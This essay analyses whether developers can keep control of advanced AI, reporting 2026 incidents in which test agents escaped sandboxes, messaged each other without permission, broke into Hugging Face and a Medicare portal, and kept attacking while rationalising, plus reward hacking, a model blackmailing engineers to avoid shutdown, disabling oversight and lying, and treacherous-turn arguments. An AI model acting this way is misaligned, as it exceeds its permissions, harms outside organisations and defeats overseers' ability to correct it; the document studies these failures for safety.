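A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In practice, models predict fragments of words, so developers would have to agree on how to count them and which text to use.

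The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. Once a model's perplexity fell below an agreed value, its developer could build a more capable one only after showing that people could still monitor it. This rule is clearer than a promise to be careful, but perplexity is an awkward measure of how far AI has surpassed people. People don't normally predict text one word at a time, so it is hard to choose a score that represents human ability. Developers can also make a model better at solving problems by rewarding correct solutions, without making it better at predicting text. This may be why Altman and Brockman want to use other tests as well.

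Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei also wants thresholds that a model may pass only with matching improvements in safety. He doesn't give values for them either, but he says a qualified agency with legal authority should set them. In both proposals, the level of the thresholds determines whether a company has to slow down at all.

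### Superintelligence needs good values

Musk has repeatedly warned that AI could become impossible to control. If people can't control a superintelligence, they have to rely on its values. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Business Today. He presumably thought people could still affect the outcome, since slowing down makes little sense if extra time can't help. The post doesn't show whether he hoped they would use the time to keep control of AI or to give it better values.

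Amodei wants AI to have good values and wants people to keep control of it. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that developers should train advanced AI with a "constitution", a set of values and principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. He also wanted developers to monitor their models constantly and share what they found, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Monitoring is useful mainly if people can still correct the problems they find, so Amodei wasn't relying on values alone. The Anthropic employees who reportedly favour a handover would rely on values much more.

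### The chance of disaster

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, puts the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction within the decade at more than 10%, according to Business Today. Hubinger is an employee rather than a founder, but he works for Amodei and knows the same models. Business Today also reports that Hinton puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%.

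The two men may not disagree. Amodei is describing how small the risk would be if people made the right choices, while Hubinger is estimating the risk given the choices they are likely to make. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% if every developer is careful and 20% otherwise, and there is an even chance that every developer will be careful. The overall chance is then 10.5%. Someone who believed this could truthfully say both that people can make the risk very small and that it is currently more than 10%. So Amodei's statement isn't very reassuring unless he also says how likely people are to make the right choices.

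### What would show the claims false

A founder can repeat a claim about control indefinitely if no evidence could count against it. The last column of the table lists evidence that might count against each claim.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Condition | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | September 2026 | The worries about AI are "made up" | None reported | An AI system does serious harm and its developer can't stop it |
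| Altman | February 2023 | Developers can learn to make AI safe by releasing it in steps | The transition to AGI is gradual | A disastrous fault appears that no earlier release had revealed |
| Sutskever and Leike, for OpenAI | July 2023 | Researchers can solve superintelligence alignment in four years | A focused effort with 20% of OpenAI's computing power | July 2027 passes without a solution that convinces other researchers |
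| Nadella | September 2026 | Superintelligence is worth pursuing only if people control it | It also helps humanity | No event could, since this is a judgement of value, but Microsoft could break with it by pursuing a system it knew it couldn't control |
| Amodei | September and November 2026 | People can build AI safely and make the risks very small | Development slows down and developers use the time for safety | A developer takes the precautions he recommends and still loses control |
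| Altman and Brockman | November 2026 | People can stay in control if AI doesn't get too far ahead of them | Developers show adequate safeguards before each threshold | People lose control of a system that had met the agreed standards |

OpenAI's claim of July 2023 is the easiest to test, because it has a deadline. Altman's and Amodei's claims of late 2026 are harder to test, because only a loss of control would clearly refute them, and by then it might be too late to act. After a disaster, a founder could also say that developers hadn't met his conditions. To rule out this excuse, the conditions would have to be specific beforehand.

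### How Altman and Amodei changed their positions

In 2023, Altman thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky. By late 2026, he would rather never build it than build it without human control. These views are consistent, because the first was about preventing anyone from building it and the second was about what a responsible developer should refuse to build. But he had clearly become more willing to accept limits on AI.

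In 2026, Altman also worried about which people would have power over AI. In April, he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that a good future "is not guaranteed" and immediately discussed who would hold power in it. In August, he told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) explains that he meant society, rather than a handful of companies, should steer AI. In the same interview, he said that AI might escape human control, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

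In September, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported. OpenAI paused training that month after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. In November, Altman said it would be very bad if the world and AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four, according to Business Today. He wrote on X that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

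Altman still wants AI to advance in steps, as he did in 2023, when OpenAI planned to release a system and learn from the faults that appeared. Under the November proposal, developers would instead have to demonstrate their safeguards before taking the next step.

Amodei has mainly changed his view of what governments should do. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is his later account of his thinking, but it is consistent with his signing the 2023 statement, which included no call to slow down.

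In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. As a starting point, Amodei recommended a modest law that would essentially have required companies to be open about their safety practices. Later that year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By November, he wanted regulators to be able to stop a company from training a model.

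Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could do so much good, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would not apply to a pause that every country joined and others could verify. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms.

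## The argument that developers can keep control

Founders who expect people to keep control of advanced AI rarely set out their reasons as a single argument, but their claims fit together into one. It has four premises:

1. AI becomes more capable in steps, and developers can test each step before taking the next.
2. When control fails, it fails early and visibly, while people can still correct the fault.
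3. Safety methods keep pace with AI's abilities, because AI helps to produce them.
4. If safety methods fall behind anyway, developers stop until they catch up.

According to this argument, developers will never run a system they can't control, because they control today's systems and each generation gives them the experience and tools to control the next. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction in mathematics, which shows that a claim is true of the number one, and that if it is true of any number it is also true of the next. If the argument is right, nobody needs to know today how to control a superintelligence.

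The argument could still hold if one of its premises were false. If safety research fell behind but developers noticed and stopped, people would keep control and go without superintelligence. If safety research always kept pace, developers would never need to stop. But developers can't fix or stop a failure they haven't noticed, so a great deal depends on how soon failures become noticeable.

### Testing each step

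Altman's 2023 case for releasing AI in stages depends on a slightly stronger system having only slightly worse faults. Developers do work in stages, and they test their models before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a series of tests that began in February 2025 with 40 exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and find hidden information. Anthropic added tests as its models improved, and it uses the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs before public release.

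The incidents of 2026 happened before that point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, and Anthropic's and Google's models broke into other organisations' systems during theirs. Developers often test a model without the public version's safeguards to find out what it can do. As Anthropic points out, this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. Otherwise, a test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

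OpenAI's trouble began even earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Many of these runs were meant to keep agents apart. The model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a policy of careful release could not have caught it.

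Testing one agent at a time can also miss what several agents do together. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them far more capable than any one would have been alone. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents with a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. The amount of computing matters too, since the agents behind most of the attack were using an extremely large amount of reasoning. A model that passes a one-hour test alone may therefore still be dangerous when it works in a group for a week.

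Developers can reply that they tested in the wrong place and can move their tests. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in this kind of training or in testing. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says it has added an exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to solve it. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. So AI does advance in steps that developers can test, but they will discover some of the dangers of a step only after taking it.

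### How soon failures show

The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long developers take to notice a failure. One was a break-in at a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates for Google come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), and the other dates come mainly from the developers' own accounts.

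| Incident | Event | Detection | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | Six to eight months |
| Other Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | About three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | May | Late July at the latest, when the testing firm told the laboratories | About two to three months |
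| OpenAI agents start exchanging messages without permission | 12 May | Late May | About two weeks |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Up to five days; nine days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know who was responsible. Three days later, unusual activity involving OpenAI's systems set off its alarm, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.

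Most of the other break-ins went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its incident two days earlier. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed some records, including those of the January break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is some reassurance. Google's case became public only in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories not to disclose such a lapse.

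Australia learned about the Medicare break-in from an email OpenAI sent on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

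Delays like these are long when the tasks that models can complete double in length about every four months, and they are much longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait between models. If a dangerous fault took as long to find, the company might by then be using the faulty model to build its successor.

OpenAI noticed part of its problem in time but didn't understand it. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI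 says the leaders who were responsible for this response did not know the message board existed or grasp what the communication meant. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and three days later, about six weeks after the internal team had seen the message board in use, they broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic found its incidents late and then misread them. It had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, and on 30 July it said they had apparently believed this. It therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic withdrew that view in its later assessment, after its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident, editing the evidence each time. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible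 harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that its own staff had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

Defenders of the argument can point out that the known intrusions, though serious, did limited harm, far short of the catastrophes that worry founders and academics. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records in Australia. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In the worst of the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

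The developers also changed course. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have stopped the test on 27 June. Newer models seem to behave better too. When Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. But the later models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one.

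How reassuring this is depends on why the harm was limited. Hugging Face contained the attack on it, but in most of the other cases nobody stepped in because nobody knew what was happening. The agents were looking for answers to their assigned tasks and generally had no use for anything else they could reach. Google says its model stopped itself each time before doing further damage. One of Anthropic's models also stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually went on attacking.

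The 2026 incidents give some support to the claim that failures become visible before they become disastrous, at least for agents with narrow goals. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. But if a more capable system had reasons to resist correction, its failures might be much harder to see.

### Whether safety research keeps up

If AI can speed up the research that makes AI more capable, it might speed up safety research too. OpenAI's Superalignment plan of 2023 relied on this. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they were already helping to develop their successors.

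In August, Anthropic reported an encouraging result. It had asked Claude to correct ten common alignment failures in other models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). Claude had to find ways of training a model further that would reduce the failure without making the model less capable. It could test ideas and revise them based on the scores. Anthropic then evaluated the best methods with tests it had held back and with Petri, a tool that simulates long, hostile conversations to see whether a model misbehaves.

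Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. For deception, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, and human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model had answered 60% of the questions honestly, closing 85% of the gap would raise this to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%. The methods also worked on models larger than those Claude had experimented on: 4.5 times as large according to Anthropic's paper, and up to 4.7 times according to its summary.

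The comparison may make Claude look a little better than it is. The paper compares Claude's methods with ideas from experienced researchers, so some of the difference could come from how often each side could test and revise its ideas. Even so, an automated researcher is useful largely because it can make many attempts cheaply.

A more serious limitation is that Claude could improve its scores on all ten failures only because someone had already worked out how to measure them. METR found that models have so far been poor at devising new tests, and Anthropic had no test for what Claude Mythos 5 did until after it had done it. Automated research might therefore fix known faults quickly but do little to reveal unknown ones.

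People also need ways to check systems that are more capable than they are. The usual proposal is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems that people trust help to supervise stronger ones. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed in four games: Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden liars, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. The study expresses differences in ability in Elo points, a scale best known from chess. On that scale, a chess player rated D points below an opponent should on average score:

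1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should score one point in eleven games, or about 9%.

Engels also examined oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Founders hope to do something very similar with successive generations of AI. Engels calculated that at a gap of 400 points, this method would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often with stronger systems. In the last two games, the overseers would do about as well as a chess player facing an opponent rated 400 points higher.

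These calculations are about games, and developers need not rely on a single check. Ten independent checks, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a trick that fools one overseer will often fool others like it. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A different kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Developers could also keep the gap between overseer and system small, as Altman and Brockman's proposed limit would do when the overseers are people.

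OpenAI's investigation suggests that existing methods can work when developers use them, and that OpenAI already had much of what it needed but failed to apply it. OpenAI had monitored the written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in the tests that led to the attack. When it later ran its monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had already used the incident to improve the monitors, so they might not do as well on the next one. OpenAI also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

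OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. This directly challenges the claim that safety methods keep pace, because OpenAI says that reading a model's reasoning would have given it a day's warning in July. A method that works well on one generation of models may work less well on the next, even if developers apply it carefully.

Training a model to be more capable can also make it less safe. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents increasingly probed the systems around them and cheated, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. They also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, yet 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping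 safely, which is a sensible remedy for a problem that earlier training helped to create.

AI clearly helps with some kinds of safety research. But for developers to keep control, safety methods have to improve as fast as the systems they are meant to control. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had very roughly doubled in speed. Doubling the pace of safety research would match that only if safety work had been keeping up beforehand and hadn't become harder since. Anthropic says its monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

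### Whether developers will stop

If safety research can't keep up, human control depends on whether developers stop. OpenAI has done so several times. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of the month. It said this had significantly delayed its research. In September, it paused training again after another escape. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

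OpenAI gave something up by pausing, so these decisions are better evidence of its intentions than a promise would be. But the training pauses came after its agents had broken out, and the argument depends on developers stopping before control fails. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the argument better, since OpenAI withheld the model based on its test results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the interruption was short. That isn't a problem if the safeguards had caught up by then, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether they had.

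In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But a company is most tempted to carry on when competitors are close, so that is when a pledge to pause is most useful, and the new policy doesn't require a pause then.

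After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still stopped its cybersecurity tests in July and later delayed training its next model. A company can pause without having promised to, and it can withdraw a promise before anyone can enforce it. Neither the dropped pledge nor the later pauses show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its place among the leading developers.

Published plans for the most capable systems are weak at every company graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, the index graded nine companies on existential safety, the category that includes plans for controlling superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this was the industry's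 weakest category, although the index credited companies for work on interpretability and on monitoring models' reasoning.

The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. They relied mainly on public documents and company disclosures, so a company with a good but secret plan would have scored badly. Secrecy can't explain every low grade, though, since Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety. The grades also predate the pauses and most of the proposals of the following months, so they may understate what some of these companies would do now.

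Developers can't stop when safeguards are inadequate unless they know what would be adequate. Russell wants them to state the yearly risk of losing control and show that it is very low. He has good reason to ask for a very low figure, because a small risk adds up if people run it every year. If the risk is r each year, the chance of losing control at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

At a risk of 1% a year, the chance over fifty years is about 40%. At one in a thousand a year, it is about 5%, and at one in a million, about one in 20,000.

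Current industry estimates are far above the low end of that range. Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year if spread evenly. Losing control is presumably at least as likely as the extinction it might cause, so on his estimate the industry would fail Russell's test by a wide margin.

Developers could object that nobody can calculate such a risk. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have few comparable records, and each new generation of systems may fail in ways the last one didn't. A company that had to give a figure might invent one. That is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but it doesn't support going ahead. If a company can't say even roughly how likely it is to lose control of its AI, it has little basis for calling its safeguards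 adequate.

A rule for stopping could work without an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. The thresholds that Altman, Brockman and Amodei propose would apply roughly the same idea to a whole model. Until someone sets those thresholds and has the authority to enforce them, each company will decide for itself whether it should stop.

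## The argument that control may fail

A developer could stop whenever its safeguards looked inadequate and still lose control, if the safeguards went on looking adequate until a system was able to defeat them. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all fear something of this kind. They express it in different ways, and none of them treats it as certain, but their reasoning comes down to four premises:

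1. AI systems will surpass people across a broad range of abilities.
2. Training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. Less capable beings can't reliably restrain more capable ones.

If all four are true, someone will probably build a system that has the wrong goals, a reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain that the danger comes from systems trying to achieve their goals, not from malice.

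The founders' argument can still hold if one of its premises is false, but critics can defeat this one by refuting a single premise. A system with bad goals does little harm if people can restrain it, and a system that nobody could restrain might do no harm if its goals were good.

### Systems that surpass people

Tegmark told CBS News that people are getting very close to being outsmarted by AI (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The same article quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says today's AI systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Hinton had been warning that AI might outsmart people within ten years. In November 2026 he said that Paul Christiano's lectures suggested it might happen within 18 months, which he found terrifying, as Freedom Bunker reported in *“That’s Terrifying”*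 (2026). Christiano helped to develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

The premise doesn't depend on a date. If Mitchell is right, people have longer to prepare but will still face the problem unless progress stops. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, argues that physical limits may slow the growth of computing infrastructure before it can support superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. This objection is stronger than Mitchell's because it could make the premise false, not just premature. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence on very little power, though perhaps not on chips like today's.

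Bengio and colleagues add that an AI could outperform people even if it were no cleverer than any one person, since it could run many copies of itself and pass information between them very quickly. They also doubt that there will be a single moment when AI overtakes people. AI systems already beat everyone at Go and have mastered some 200 languages, but they lag behind people at other things. On this view, the risk rises steadily as systems get better at dangerous skills, such as hacking and persuasion.

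That suggests a weaker premise that is easier to defend, namely that AI will surpass people at the skills it would need to escape control. This could happen soon even if Mitchell is right about general ability. But a system with such uneven skills might also be easier to catch, and a brilliant hacker that loses track of its plan after two days is less dangerous than one that can keep following it.

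### Goals that training gets wrong

Developers reward a modern AI system for some behaviour, instead of writing a goal into it, and hope it acquires the goal they had in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can fail.

In goal misspecification, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Lawmakers have the same problem, because people work hard to find loopholes that let them profit from obeying the letter of a law but not its spirit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by Bengio, describes an experiment in which people meant to reward a system for correct answers, but their feedback made it better at convincing them it was right without making it more accurate.

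In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. The Report describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to where it used to be. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not have learned which one the researchers intended, however long it practised on those levels. Testing it on similar levels would not have revealed the problem.

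Today's models know more about what people mean than this very simple agent did, but the premise concerns what a system aims at. They have learned from enormous amounts of text, and a model asked to tidy a kitchen knows without being told that it shouldn't throw away the passports on the table. This improvement makes some old examples of disastrously literal machines look dated. Still, a system can know what people want without sharing their aims, as a confidence trickster does with his victim. Introducing Christiano's lecture, Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", according to Freedom Bunker.

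The incidents of 2026 support Hinton's distinction. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. It is hard to believe they didn't know their developers would disapprove. They were still working on the tasks they had been given, but training had not made them respect the limits on how to do them.

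It is unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. Anthropic's later models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the same simulation, but they had recognised that it was a simulation. The premise is only that training is unreliable, and the evidence for that is strong. It is less certain that the errors will be large enough to matter, which depends on what a system with a slightly wrong goal would do.

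### Why most goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals will share some subgoals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Similarly, a surgeon, a missionary and a bank robber have different goals but can all use more money. For an AI system, the shared subgoals would include staying switched on, gaining resources, learning about and controlling its surroundings, and improving itself.

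Self-preservation is the simplest case. Suppose a system will achieve its goal with probability p if it keeps running, and that there is a probability q that people will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then:

p × (1 − q)

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it stays on, and a 20% chance of being switched off first. It will succeed 72% of the time, or 90% if it disables its off switch. The calculation is the same whether the goal is curing malaria or winning at chess. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, quotes Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similar reasoning applies to resources, because more computers or money would raise the chance of success for almost any goal. It also applies to the goal itself, since a system whose goal is to cure malaria will cure less of it if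 someone changes that goal.

Bengio and colleagues describe how these subgoals could bring a system into conflict with people. A system that wanted to be sure of staying on would have reason to stop depending on anyone who could switch it off. While it was weaker than people, it would have reason to hide this aim and behave well, then turn on them once it could win. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". If the system learned that its developer was about to replace it, it might act early despite poor odds. People and the system might make a deal in the meantime, but the deal would probably hold only until the system no longer needed it.

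The argument that control may fail doesn't depend on a machine fearing death. Some critics object that animals fear death because of evolution, and that a machine won't unless somebody builds that fear in. That may well be true, but a system sent to fetch coffee would still avoid being switched off, even if it were indifferent to its own survival, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

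A better objection is that the calculation leaves out the cost of resisting. Disabling an off switch takes effort, and people might notice. If achieving the goal is worth V to the system and resisting costs C, then resisting is worthwhile only if:

p × q × V > C

V is small for a system whose goal is to book a flight by five o'clock, so it has little reason to fight its owner. Bengio and colleagues accept something like this, since they list narrow expertise, restricted actions and short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent safer. But companies want agents with broad expertise that can work for weeks on ambitious projects, and competition rewards whoever builds them. Nobody knows how to count goals, so "most goals" may be the wrong way to state the premise. It is more plausible as a claim about the goals of the agents that companies are trying to build.

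There is already some evidence of such subgoals. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear case of seeking access as a means to something else, but not of self-preservation. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* mentions the best-known example of self-preservation, an Anthropic test in which a model tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. The International AI Safety Report describes other laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. But researchers had told those models to achieve their goal "at all costs", which was close to asking for such behavior.

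### Whether the less capable can restrain the more capable

In December 2024, Hinton asked how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He could think of only one, a baby controlling its mother, and added that evolution had worked hard to make that possible, according to B1TV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că există până la 20% șanse*. He said that people would be like three-year-olds compared with very powerful AI.

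There are more examples than he allows. Prison guards hold people cleverer than they are, and voters remove leaders who understand government far better than they do. In such cases, the people doing the restraining have set up the situation in advance, outnumber the people they restrain, or control something those people need. Barriers with no intelligence, such as locked doors, can also restrain people.

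Bengio and colleagues would reply that these arrangements depend on a balance of power. A guard and a prisoner are both human and have similar abilities. Two countries with nuclear weapons keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but the peace would be less stable if one of them found a way to win. Even a predator has to leave some prey alive to keep eating. They think AI is more like an invasive species, because developers design it to do what people do, and native species that face a much stronger competitor for the same role tend to end up with a smaller one, if they survive.

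Both sides are probably right, but about different gaps in intelligence between an AI and its overseers. Guards can use rules, locks and greater numbers to hold someone moderately cleverer than they are, but this gets harder as the gap widens. In Engels's calculations, too, oversight fails more often with a wider gap. Nobody knows how wide the gap would be between people and the first system that had reason to escape.

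People could also compensate for being less capable than an AI system by limiting its access to the world. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A system confined to one computer could still influence the people who talk to it, and one limited to acting online could still do a lot, because a person could now run an organisation entirely over the internet. Complete isolation would be safer, but it would make a superintelligence useless because nobody could consult it.

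### What the computability result proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. The paper, published in a journal in 2021, builds on the "halting problem", the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

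Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker, which could examine any program and its input and say whether running it would harm people. They could then choose any program T and input I, and ask the checker about a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on the input I.
2. When T finishes, harm people.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program could always tell whether another program will harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program T and input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then harms people once T finishes. The new program is harmful only if T finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T finishes. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude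 that nobody could compute whether to let it act.

The proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines containment as stopping a system when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, so the checker must never raise a false alarm. A more cautious checker could block everything it couldn't prove safe. It would block many harmless programs. It might also block all the useful ones, but the theorem doesn't show that. The theorem also doesn't cover a monitor that watches a program run and interrupts it, which doesn't need to predict everything in advance.

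The theorem also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to the programs on a phone. The paper acknowledges that people use phones every day without proof that no app will start a nuclear war. Engineers can prove that some restricted programs are safe, such as those that schedule trains, but the paper argues that a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way because it would have to take in the state of the whole world to be useful. The paper adds that it isn't obvious that the practical safety of ordinary software would carry over to a superintelligence, and that computability theory can't settle the question.

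So the result rules out a single test that works perfectly on every possible AI system. This is consistent with Amodei's view that the risk can be very small but never zero. The result leaves open whether people can restrain a particular system that they have built, limited and studied, which is a question for engineers.

### The academics' own probabilities

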